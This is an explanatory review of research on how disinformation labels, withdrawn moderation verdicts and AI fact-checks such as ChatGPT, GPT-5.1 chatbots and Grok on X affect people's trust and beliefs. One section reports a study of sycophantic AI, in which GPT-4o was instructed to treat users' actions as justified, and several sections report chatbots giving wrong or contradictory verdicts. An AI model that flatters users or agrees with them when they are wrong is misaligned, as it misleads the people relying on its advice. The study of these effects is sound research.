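Hannah Bradby, writing on the website Cost of Living in April 2022, accepted that a disinformation campaign was under way, apparently coordinated from abroad. But she argued that social services had committed real injustices against immigrants, and that the state had ignored complaints about them for so long that people were ready to believe conspiracy theories. Rumours that "the Social will take your child" were much older than the campaign and had already made some parents afraid to ask for help, even when their children were in distress or involved with criminals.

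The critics' complaint and the government's denial are mostly about different claims, so both could be right. The government denied that social services kidnap children or systematically target Muslims. Bradby is concerned that they remove immigrants' children disproportionately often, sometimes for vague reasons. A law that makes no distinction between religions can still be applied unevenly, and Sweden does not collect the ethnic statistics that would help settle the question. A spokesperson for social services said the cases named on social media involved criminal activity in the home. If true, this would explain those cases without resolving the general suspicion.

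A parent with the narrower complaint may take the word "disinformation" as a response to that complaint. In Huang's experiment on the Chinese train crash, people stopped believing the story about compensation but kept the suspicion behind it. A Swedish parent could likewise accept that nobody is kidnapping children and still distrust social services as much as before. Politicians can appeal to that remaining distrust without repeating the falsehood. Bradby describes a new party, Nyans, which avoided the word "kidnapping" and campaigned on how vague the grounds for removing children were.

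News coverage may also have treated different complaints as one. In the bachelor's thesis *Berättelser om missnöje, misstro & sårbarhet*, Galvan (2025) studied 39 Swedish news articles about the campaign and found that they reproduced a division between "us" and "them". Galvan did not study readers, so the thesis can't show whether the coverage affected their trust.

Nobody appears to have published figures on how much the families concerned trusted social services before and after the government's statements. Giandomenico and Linderstål (2025), in a factsheet reviewed by a member of the Psychological Defence Agency, write that mistrust and anger caused by the false story still affect social workers' safety, but they give no measurements. National surveys would not show the change, because Swedes in general have high trust in their authorities and a large loss of trust in a small minority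 would barely affect the average.

The distrust existed before the government called anything disinformation, so the label did not create it. It is unknown whether the label then increased the distrust, reduced it or made no difference. Even a survey showing a fall in trust after 2022 could not isolate the label's effect, because the rumour, the label and the families' own dealings with social services would all have been affecting trust at the same time.

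The government had a chance to find out. The National Board of Health and Welfare prepared information about social services in several languages. If it had sent this material to some randomly chosen areas a few months before the others, a survey in the meantime could have compared trust among parents who had received it and parents who had not.

### The claim that Facebook removed and then allowed

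Facebook changed its policy on a claim about the origin of COVID-19 twice in little over a year. According to its *Combating COVID-19 Misinformation Across Our Apps* (2020), in March 2020 the company left theories about the virus's origin to its fact-checking partners because they did not directly cause physical harm. On 8 February 2021 it began removing the claim that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". It stopped on 26 May 2021, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. Facebook announced both changes in updates to a post by a company vice president, Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020).

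Removal goes further than a label because it hides the claim altogether, but it also conveys a verdict on the claim. In an explanation reproduced in Brief19 (2021), Facebook called the theory that the COVID-19 virus was man-made a common hoax that several fact-checkers had debunked. From December 2020, Facebook also notified some users who had interacted with a COVID-19 post it later removed, explaining why the post was false.

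After the reversal, Facebook treated the claim as unsettled rather than false. On paper, the rule had covered only part of the debate about laboratories, because a natural virus could escape from a laboratory without anybody having made it. But Facebook's staff blurred this distinction in an internal email, where they described the rule as removing the "Wuhan lab leak theory".

That email appears in the House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the committee's Republican majority staff, which argues that the Biden White House coerced technology companies into censorship. The emails it quotes are more informative than its commentary. In June 2021, Facebook staff told Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, that they had adopted the rule after public pressure and "tense conversations" with the new administration. They called the reversal "ultimately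 a bad outcome". Zuckerberg replied that when the company compromises its standards under pressure from an administration, "we'll often regret it later". A month later, an employee asked about the rule wrote, "We shouldn't have done it."

These emails are good evidence that political pressure influenced the decision, though not that it was the only cause. Employees wrote them months later, when the rule had become an embarrassment, and mentioned pressure from others besides the White House. In its account of the February decision, the committee cites no White House request to remove this claim and describes Facebook as acting pre-emptively.

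Under the model by Radkani and colleagues, users who knew about the pressure would have had reason to think Facebook cared less about accuracy, and so to give its verdicts less weight. But hardly any users could have known about it in 2021, because the emails became public only years later.

### Trust after the reversal

The surveys closest to the reversal measured trust in institutions other than Facebook. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Public Trust in CDC, FDA, and Fauci Holds Steady, Survey Shows* compares American surveys from April and June 2021, before and after the reversal. Trust in the CDC, the FDA and Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic, hardly changed. The reversal therefore did not coincide with a general collapse of trust in health authorities.

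Polls on the origin of the virus are easier to find. Gigafact (2021) collected several of them, and the table adds Annenberg's.

| Poll | Claim | Share who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, before 2021's debate | The virus was made in a laboratory | Nearly 30% |
| Annenberg, April 2021 | China's government created it as a weapon | 31% |
| Annenberg, June 2021 | China's government created it as a weapon | 35% |
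| Morning Consult, early June 2021 | It spilled from a virology laboratory in China | 46% |
| Politico-Harvard, late June 2021 | It leaked from a laboratory in China | 52% |
| Economist/YouGov, early June 2021 | It originated in a Chinese laboratory | 58% |

The polls in the table asked about different claims, and three polls within a single month differed by 12 points, so the increase from 30% before Facebook's reversal to more than 50% after it may not reflect an equally large change in belief. Only Annenberg asked the same question before and after the reversal, and it found that belief rose by four points.

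Other institutions also changed their positions. The Washington Times (2021) lists a retraction by PolitiFact and corrections by The Washington Post and The New York Times, all of which had called the laboratory theory debunked. Fox 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made* reports that Biden ordered a new intelligence inquiry into the origin on the day of Facebook's announcement. News outlets also reported that scientists in Wuhan had gone to hospital in November 2019. Any of these could have persuaded people, including many who never heard of Facebook's rule.

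The polls suggest that the earlier verdicts left no lasting partisan split over the theory. In the Politico-Harvard poll, 59% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats believed in a laboratory leak, according to The Week's *Poll*. Such agreement is unusual for a theory that President Donald Trump had promoted. Democrats might have been expected to trust the original verdicts more, so the agreement may mean that they changed their minds when the verdicts changed.

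Some scientists believe that the early dismissals did lasting damage. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, a letter in a scientific journal, argues that these dismissals, including Facebook's removals, helped to break public trust in science, but it gives no measurements. *Outsciencing the scientists*, a survey in seven European countries, found that people who thought somebody had deliberately released the virus had less than half the odds of trusting scientists. But people who already distrust scientists may be more likely to believe in a deliberate release, and the survey can't show which came first.

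The evidence shows that Facebook withdrew a verdict and that its staff regretted issuing it, but not whether the withdrawal raised or lowered anyone's trust. A modest loss is plausible, because in experiments a broadcaster that retracted a story lost a little trust, and a Chinese government denial that proved false made the next denial much less credible. The people most likely to have lost trust in Facebook were those whose posts it had deleted, and an ordinary national poll would include few of them.

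Withdrawn verdicts can also serve as ammunition for a long time. In April 2025, Trump's administration launched a website stating that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory and accusing Biden of demonising "disfavored narratives", reports Rascius (2025), in *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*

### How often Facebook was wrong, and what it measured

To judge Facebook fairly, a user would need to know how often its verdicts were wrong. In *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's parent company, Meta, reports that the company was removing about 80 different claims and had changed its position on at least two, the origin of the virus and its death rate. This count may leave out other errors, because Meta had not gone back to the health authorities to ask whether the remaining claims were still false.

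The Oversight Board recommended that Meta define "false" as false on the best evidence available when it last reviewed a claim. A later reversal would then contradict the original verdict less sharply. The definition would help only if users saw it and Meta did review the claims, which is why the Board proposed regular reviews. The World Health Organization ended the global emergency about two weeks after the Board's opinion, and Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* says the company then reassessed its approach.

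Research on the removals has mostly measured how content circulated. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) compared sharing after Facebook introduced its vaccine policies with a projection from earlier trends. Shares on anti-vaccine pages were 74% below the projection on average, but shares in anti-vaccine groups did not fall. The projection assumes the earlier trends would have continued without the policies, which is a strong assumption during a vaccination campaign. As on Weibo, a fall in sharing would not show that anyone had changed their mind.

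Clicks are a poor measure of belief. Facebook reported in 2020 that 95% of the time, people who saw a fact-checker's warning on a COVID-19 post did not go on to view the post. Some of them will have believed the warning, while others had no interest in the post or had already seen it elsewhere. Few people also look for the reasons behind a verdict. Meta told the Oversight Board that over 90 days in late 2022, an average of 3% of Facebook users and 19% of Instagram users clicked to see why a post had its label. In experiments, explanations increased trust in fact-checks, but they can't do that for people who never open them.

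Meta has run a more informative test, in which it randomly varied how often users around the world saw "neutral" labels. These linked COVID-19 posts to official health information without judging whether the posts were accurate. One group saw the labels without limit, one saw each label once every three days, one saw each label once every 30 days, and a fourth saw none. The group on the 30-day limit clicked through to the official information at the highest rate. The prevalence of COVID-19 misinformation did not differ significantly between users who saw every label and the other groups, and Meta later stopped using the labels.

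Users in different groups share posts with each other, so this experiment may have missed some effects on what circulated. A survey of each group's trust and beliefs would have been less affected by this sharing. Meta could have run such a survey in May 2021 by telling a random half of the users whose posts it had removed about the rule change, then asking both halves how much they trusted its other verdicts.

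## Experiments on verdicts and warnings that come from AI

Social media companies have moved away from professional fact-checkers and put chatbots on their platforms instead. On X, a user who doubts a post can ask the chatbot Grok whether it is true and get an answer with reasons. A chatbot will assess almost any claim, even one about an event it has no information on. It can also say it isn't sure, which fact-checkers rarely do in public.

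### An early test with GPT-3.5

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested such verdicts from ChatGPT in March 2023. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which had no web search. Much better models have since replaced it, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The study recruited 2,159 Americans, who each saw 40 real political headlines. Half of the headlines were true and half were false, and half of each set favoured Democrats. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines. A second group saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and a third could click a button to see the answer.

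| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

ChatGPT identified nearly all the false headlines, but its answers did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. People who saw every answer scored 4.5 percentage points lower at this than the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. People who could click a button to see the answers did about as well as the control group. Neither group got better at choosing which headlines to share.

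Most of the damage came from six headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the two false headlines it labeled unsure rose by 9.12 points. Weighted by the number of headlines, these changes account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points. The 18 correct "false" verdicts should have offset this, but DeVerna and colleagues report no significant drop in belief from them. They had not planned the analysis by verdict, and the rise in belief may not hold for false headlines other than these two.

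ChatGPT's answers were more useful than these results suggest. It called 20% of the true headlines false and 90% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.22. It was unsure about 65% of the true headlines and only 10% of the false ones, a ratio of 6.5, so on this set of headlines "unsure" was strong evidence that a headline was true. A reader who knew these rates and initially gave every headline a 50% chance of being true should have lowered that estimate to 18% after "false" and raised it to 87% after "unsure". That alone would have produced a discernment of 50 points.

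*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, counted every "unsure" as a mistake and put ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. That figure doesn't show how informative the "unsure" answers were. But participants had no way of knowing ChatGPT's record, which depended on the choice of headlines. The true headlines were more recent than the false ones, so ChatGPT was less likely to have seen them in training. If the false headlines had been equally recent, "unsure" might have given no information about whether a headline was true.

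In the same study, fact-checks written by a human raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. The comparison with AI is unfair because the human fact-checks gave a clear, correct verdict on every headline, along with whether its publisher was trustworthy. DeVerna and colleagues also collected these data a year later, at reviewers' request, and did not tell participants that a human had written the fact-checks. The result shows that clear, correct verdicts help people, but it does not show that people prefer to hear them from a human.

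About half of the participants who had the button opened nearly all the answers, and the rest opened only a handful. When ChatGPT had correctly called a headline false, people who opened the answer were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who left it closed. The answers probably did not cause this difference. People may have looked up headlines they already believed, perhaps hoping for confirmation, and then ignored the verdict.

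### GPT-5.1 with web search

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave people a much better fact-checker, a chatbot that ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web during the conversation and cited its sources. It began each answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". Across two studies, 705 American participants each rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a scale of 1 to 5. They then discussed each headline with the chatbot for as long as they liked and rated the headline again.

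The chatbot came in a left-leaning and a right-leaning version. The left-leaning version gave the correct verdict on 88% to 91% of headlines, depending on the study and on whether the headlines were true. The right-leaning version was correct on 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 86% of true ones. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Verdict | True headlines, study 1 | True headlines, study 2 | False headlines, study 1 | False headlines, study 2 |
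|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.93 | +1.09 | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts helped a great deal, but wrong ones did real harm. People were somewhat resistant to a mistaken "True" verdict, which raised trust in false headlines less than half as much as a correct one raised trust in true headlines, perhaps because some of the false headlines still looked implausible. They showed no such resistance to a mistaken "False", which lowered trust in true headlines by about a point. That was slightly more than a correct "False" lowered trust in false headlines, though trust in true headlines was also higher to begin with.

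The studies had no group that rated the headlines twice without using the chatbot, so some of the change may come from people reconsidering their ratings or giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Reconsidering alone can't explain why trust in true headlines rose after one verdict and fell after the other.

### A chatbot with politics

He and colleagues made the two versions partisan by restricting their sources and telling them which outlook to adopt. Participants read that one version used outlets such as The Guardian and The Huffington Post and the other used outlets such as Fox News and Breitbart, and most recognised the slant.

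The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference. In the first study, when a chatbot confirmed a true headline that was far from people's own politics, their trust in the headline rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant, and more if it seemed moderate. For false headlines, its perceived politics did not matter. Lee and colleagues had found something similar with their fictional partisan fact-checkers, who could correct the other side's supporters almost as well as their own.

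In the second study, people could choose their chatbot. 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning version, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Republicans on X also tend to pick Grok over its more neutral rival Perplexity, according to preliminary research that He and colleagues cite.

Both versions of the chatbot had to consult fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which kept their verdicts mostly accurate. The studies therefore show that people will accept a correct verdict from a chatbot whose politics they don't share, but not how they respond when a chatbot's politics determine its verdict. In that case, their willingness to listen across party lines would make them easier to mislead.

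### What better accuracy changes

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbot helped people and ChatGPT had not. Their chatbot could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, their headlines were all recent, and people talked to the chatbot live instead of reading a prepared answer.

Accuracy can't be the whole explanation. If each of GPT-3.5's verdicts had changed trust by the amount He and colleagues measured for that kind of verdict, the gap between trust in true and false headlines would still have widened, by about 0.3 points using figures from their first study and 0.9 using figures from their second. People who talked to the newer chatbot gave a correct "False" far more weight than the 2023 participants did, so the conversation or the cited sources probably mattered too.

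The chatbot's accuracy does determine how often each kind of change happens. The next table uses the figures from the first study by He and colleagues and leaves out "Unverifiable" verdicts. It assumes that people react to each verdict the same way however accurate the chatbot is.

| Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 | Change in the trust gap between true and false headlines | Change in trust in a true headline called false |
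|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | +0.46 | −0.96 |
| 90% | 100 | +1.40 | −0.96 |
| 99% | 10 | +1.68 | −0.96 |

A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the average result improves. But when it labels a true story false, readers lose as much trust in that story as before, because they can't tell from the verdict that it is wrong.

Each mistake may even do more harm if people notice how accurate the chatbot is. Suppose a reader gives a true headline a 50% chance of being true and knows how often the chatbot is right. A mistaken "False" lowers that estimate to 40% if the chatbot is right 60% of the time, to 10% if it is right 90% of the time, and to 1% if it is right 99% of the time. The reader is perfectly calibrated in all three cases, but the mistake does more harm to the person telling the true story when the chatbot is more accurate.

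Mistakes are also concentrated in particular stories. The chatbots tested by He and colleagues nearly always gave the same verdict on the same headline, whoever asked. A chatbot that is wrong about a story will therefore mislead almost everyone who uses it to check that story. DeVerna and colleagues expect automated fact-checkers to struggle most with breaking news, when readers also have the least other information. Web search helps only once a reliable source has published something about the story.

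### Whether people mind that it is AI

Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, told 3,978 participants across three experiments either that a human had produced a fact-check or that AI had assisted. The fact-checks improved discernment even among participants who were told that AI had assisted and had no positive attitude towards AI beforehand. In some cases, Republicans thought the fact-check less politically biased when told that AI was involved. DeVerna and colleagues also found that attitudes towards AI made little difference to their main results.

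AI may be the most persuasive source for some readers. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, it was the most persuasive source for people with a low opinion of news organizations, who made up at least half of the participants. Their low opinion had no detectable effect on how well AI warnings worked. Across the whole sample, AI's lead over the other sources was small, and it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

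He and colleagues link such results to the "machine heuristic", a tendency to assume that machines are objective and accurate. In terms of the model by Radkani and colleagues, a reader who suspects journalists of wanting to hurt one side may not suspect a computer program of having any motive. In the earlier example of an authority that cared little about accuracy, removing its bias against the target lowered the likelihood ratio of a debunking from 0.87 to 0.30.

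This advantage may not last. An earlier experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, cited in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, found that AI warnings were the least effective at discouraging people from sharing false news and fact-checkers' warnings the most effective. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, warnings appeared only on false posts, so participants never saw the AI make a mistake. A chatbot is also less neutral than it seems, because its owner decides which sources it uses and how it frames an answer. Users who come to believe that a chatbot speaks for its owner could start to treat it like any other interested party, although the results for partisan chatbots suggest that they would still often follow its verdicts.

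If people who distrust the news listen to AI, they will also listen when it is wrong, and may then be slow to accept a newspaper's correction. None of these experiments tested mistaken AI warnings separately on people who distrust the news.

### Tags for AI-generated content

People treat an "AI-generated" tag a little like a verdict on whether something is true, although it isn't one. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first, Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them true, in either the original wording or a version by ChatGPT.

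The tag lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7% of the scale, compared with 9.3% for a label saying "False". The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, and for headlines rewritten by ChatGPT and human-written ones tagged by mistake. Like a general warning, the tag made participants more doubtful without helping them tell true headlines from false ones. Without tags, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. Tagging these versions lowered their rating by 0.21 points, nearly cancelling that gain.

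In the second experiment, some participants read an explanation of what the tag meant. The tag had no significant effect when they read that AI had only polished a journalist's article or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. It lowered ratings when they read that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, and by about as much when they read no explanation. People apparently assume that AI did everything unless told otherwise. A newspaper that uses AI only to polish its articles would therefore lose credibility if it tagged them without explaining this.

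Familiarity with generative AI may also reduce the loss of trust. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, and half of them saw a line at the end crediting it to ChatGPT. The line lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. The drop was about 0.08 points among people who had first read a short introduction to generative AI, and about 0.24 among the rest. The researchers had expected the introduction to make the drop larger. They ran the study in mid-2024, when about half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so the effect of the line may be smaller today.

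*Labeling AI-generated media online* found in two experiments that labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This is welcome when the claim is false, but *That's another doom I haven't thought about* found that labeling also made people believe true claims less when they came with labeled images, and false claims more when they came with unlabeled, human-made ones.

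Altay and Gilardi found no such change for untagged headlines, and no loss of trust in the news. The results may differ because tags work differently on text than on pictures, or because the picture study told participants to identify posts with false claims, which gave them a reason to use every tag as a clue. People scrolling through a feed have no such task. Altay and Gilardi recommend marking false AI content as false, since a tag about its origin is a weaker warning and also applies to true content.

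### Warning people about a flattering chatbot

Some warnings are about the AI itself. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Lawmakers have considered requiring warnings about it.

In one experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Three groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout, and a control group saw none. One group read only that the chatbot was AI and not human. Another read a warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third read the same warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being.

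The plain notice had no measurable effect. The table shows the effects of the two warnings in standard deviations, with 95% margins of error for the last two outcomes.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms added |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
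| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

People who saw a warning trusted the chatbot less, but they were not significantly less convinced that they had been right, or significantly more willing to apologise or put things right. The chatbot apparently went on influencing them despite their distrust. Martel and Rand found that people who said they distrusted fact-checkers still followed their labels. In both cases, the trust people reported was a poor guide to what would change their minds.

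The paper's title is more definite than its data justify. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a warning made no meaningful difference only if the margin of error ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. The shorter warning did not meet that standard for making amends or for the belief that one was in the right. The longer one met it for making amends but not for the belief. The estimated drop in that belief was only slightly smaller than the drop in perceived objectivity, which was significant. So the warnings may have reduced the chatbot's influence a little, but a large reduction is very unlikely.

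Ibrahim and colleagues offer several explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings left that feeling intact. People may also accept that chatbots flatter others but doubt that it is happening to them. The banner also applied to the whole conversation, so it could not identify which sentences were flattery or show what a franker adviser would have said. Even people who took it seriously therefore had little to help them correct their opinions.

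### When an AI warning makes calibration worse

Most of these experiments measured belief or trust, but not whether people's confidence matched how often they were right. Their results still show where people are likely to be too confident or not confident enough.

People may wrongly assume that a chatbot's verdicts are as reliable in one setting as in another. Suppose a chatbot labels 90% of false headlines and 5% of true ones "False". In a test where half the headlines are false, as in both fact-checking experiments, 95% of its "False" verdicts are correct. In a feed where one headline in 20 is false, only about half are. He and colleagues found that a "False" verdict lowered trust at least as much when it was wrong, so readers can't be relied on to spot the wrong ones. The problem is greatest if a platform attaches verdicts to everything, and smaller if people ask only about posts they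 already doubt, since more of those will be false.

When a chatbot says it is unsure, it misleads readers who don't know why. GPT-3.5 was often unsure because a story was new, which is no evidence that the story is false. If a chatbot has searched the web and found no support, that is at least some reason for suspicion. Readers reacted inconsistently to both kinds of doubt. "Unsure" made people believe false headlines more in the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, and "Unverifiable" lowered trust in true headlines in one study by He and colleagues but not in the other. A chatbot could help by explaining why it is unsure, for example that it has no information about events after a certain date.

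Calibration can also suffer when a warning is about something other than what the reader is trying to judge. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* tested the judgment and confidence of 1,354 participants on 24 posts. With AI tags present, participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, scoring 0.41 rather than 0.47 on a measure where zero means guessing. Their confidence did not change, so their calibration got worse unless they had been underconfident before. They also relied on the tags without thinking very highly of them. Among those who saw only correct tags, almost half had the impression that some human-made pictures had been tagged by mistake.

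People who assume that a platform labels every deepfake may mistake the unlabelled ones for real pictures. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which only 33% of the deepfakes that experts had identified carried a label from the platform. If one picture in ten is a deepfake and a third of deepfakes are labelled, about 7% of unlabelled pictures are still deepfakes, compared with 10% of all pictures.

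Warning people about an AI adviser does little to improve their calibration if the advice itself stays the same. People in the sycophancy experiment could think less of the chatbot yet remain almost as sure that they were in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a similar result by Marvel and Ju, in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions. Such a warning could even worsen calibration if it convinces people that they are now on their guard.

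Readers are most exposed to all these errors when they see a verdict without the evidence for it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people judge an AI system's verdicts, some of them wrong, on real claims, and let them open the two documents behind each verdict. Participants named the documents as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right or certain. Those who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. The documents were one click away, on the same screen. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues describe, which linked to evidence on other websites, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

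## AI fact-checks observed in use on social media

Users on X decide which claims people see and which chatbot judges them, whereas researchers make these choices in experiments. When users tag Grok or Perplexity under a post, the bot's answer appears publicly in the thread.

When Meta dropped professional fact-checkers in the United States in 2025, it chose to replace them with community notes, a system X already used (Glauser, 2026, *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*). On X, volunteers propose short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. An algorithm favours notes approved by raters who have usually disagreed, and X displays a note under the post only if it scores high enough. This process gives some protection against charges of bias, but it takes time.

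### Who asks which bot

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, analysed all 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests they could identify that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

Republicans were 59% more likely than Democrats to use Grok, and Democrats were 16% more likely than Republicans to use Perplexity, according to Rand's posts about the paper. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans. Grok, like Perplexity, rated posts by Republicans inaccurate more often than posts by Democrats. The ratings cover only posts that users chose to question, so they can't show how accurate each party's posts are overall.

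### How often the bots were right

When both bots judged the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other false. In the remaining third, at least one gave a less definite verdict.

Renault and colleagues also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts.

| Verdicts compared with those of human fact-checkers | Agreement |
|---|---|
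| Grok's replies on X | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's replies on X | 57.7% |
| Grok-4, used directly through its programming interface | 64% |
| Other human fact-checkers | 64.0% |

In an earlier version of *Fact-check?*, a bot agreed with fact-checkers 55% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. The fifth version, from September 2026, has a larger sample of 188 posts (Wack and Warren, 2026). In that sample, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. The gap nearly closed, partly because these fact-checkers agreed with each other less than the first group did.

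According to Glauser, the bots also rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that Community Notes had marked as misleading. Some of these ratings may be compatible with the notes, because a post can be accurate and still mislead. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had judged true and found that 37% of them addressed framing, context or side details without disputing the main claim.

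Results from newer tests vary widely with the questions asked. In January 2026 the 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). A month later, many of the six chatbots in Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* answered over 90% of multiple-choice questions about that day's news correctly, but they did much worse when a question contained a slightly wrong premise, as questions about false posts do.

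NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that by August 2026, chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods in 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda. In the same month, however, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims and fake content that the charity had already published articles about.

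AI fact-checks remain weakest on breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined 312 answers that Grok gave in June 2025 about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the answers wrongly said that it showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the claim within the same minute, whereas the chatbots that He and colleagues tested nearly always gave the same verdict on the same headline. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, lists later errors about the Bondi Beach attack and US strikes on Iran, though he thinks Grok may be right more often than wrong overall.

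When AI fact-checks are inconsistent, users can ask again until they get the answer they want, then show it to others. If 31% of answers call a fake genuine and each answer is independent, a user who asks three times has a 67% chance of getting at least one such answer.

The bots' confidence ratings are little help in spotting these errors. Lenz, a fact-checking company, gave 997 claims to five leading models. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers, yet even on claims with clear-cut verdicts, all five agreed only about half the time.

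### What happened when people knew which bot it was

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. The bots' fact-checks changed participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. But when participants knew which bot had written a fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok's fact-checks but not to Perplexity's. Rand adds that trust in Grok is also highly polarized.

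In laboratory tests by He and colleagues, a chatbot's perceived politics made little difference. Participants used an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas many people already have an opinion of Grok and its creator, Elon Musk.

Grok's reputation also seems to differ from its behaviour. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions as the most left-wing among the major models of late summer 2025. Mantzarlis notes that Grok still relies on sources Musk has disparaged, such as Wikipedia and Reuters.

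A Democrat who thinks Grok favours Republicans has some reason to discount it when it defends a Republican's post. But the reasoning of Radkani and colleagues implies that the same Democrat should find Grok especially convincing when it calls a Republican's post false, because that verdict goes against its supposed bias. Someone who ignores Grok altogether also misses these verdicts, which are common.

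People who would ignore a platform's labels may benefit from choosing their own fact-checker. They give more weight to verdicts from a bot they trust, which improves their beliefs if the bot is accurate. But two people who ask different bots about the same post may get opposite answers, each from a source they trust. Like Karim and Lena, they could then disagree about the labellers as well as the claim. Rand sees a first sign of "different political tribes, different AI referees".

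*Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026), a commentary, argues that fact-checking in polarized settings is already often part of partisan or state-aligned systems. So far the two bots contradict each other much less often than the phrase "multipolar AI order" suggests, and both judge Republican posts more harshly. This could change if owners or governments steered the bots' verdicts.

### Many requests, few readers

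Grok's answers usually reach few people, whereas a platform's label reaches everyone who sees the post. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied a random sample of 169,137 exchanges in all languages from March to May 2025. The median answer had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Only 18% of the prompts asked Grok to verify something, while 37% asked for other information and the rest included debates and jokes. About 77% of the users asked Grok only once.

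Some of Grok's answers do get attention. In the million posts collected for *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), Grok's replies got 39 likes on average, compared with 55 for users' replies. Within the same conversation, Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Readers may have considered the matter settled or seen no point in arguing with a bot.

Grok and Community Notes mostly deal with different posts. Of the 69,157 posts that users asked Grok about in the study by Bobek and colleagues, only 4.9% received any note, displayed or not. Grok typically answered within three minutes of being asked, while the median displayed note appeared 21 hours after the post. In 86% of cases where a post got a displayed note, somebody had asked Grok about it first.

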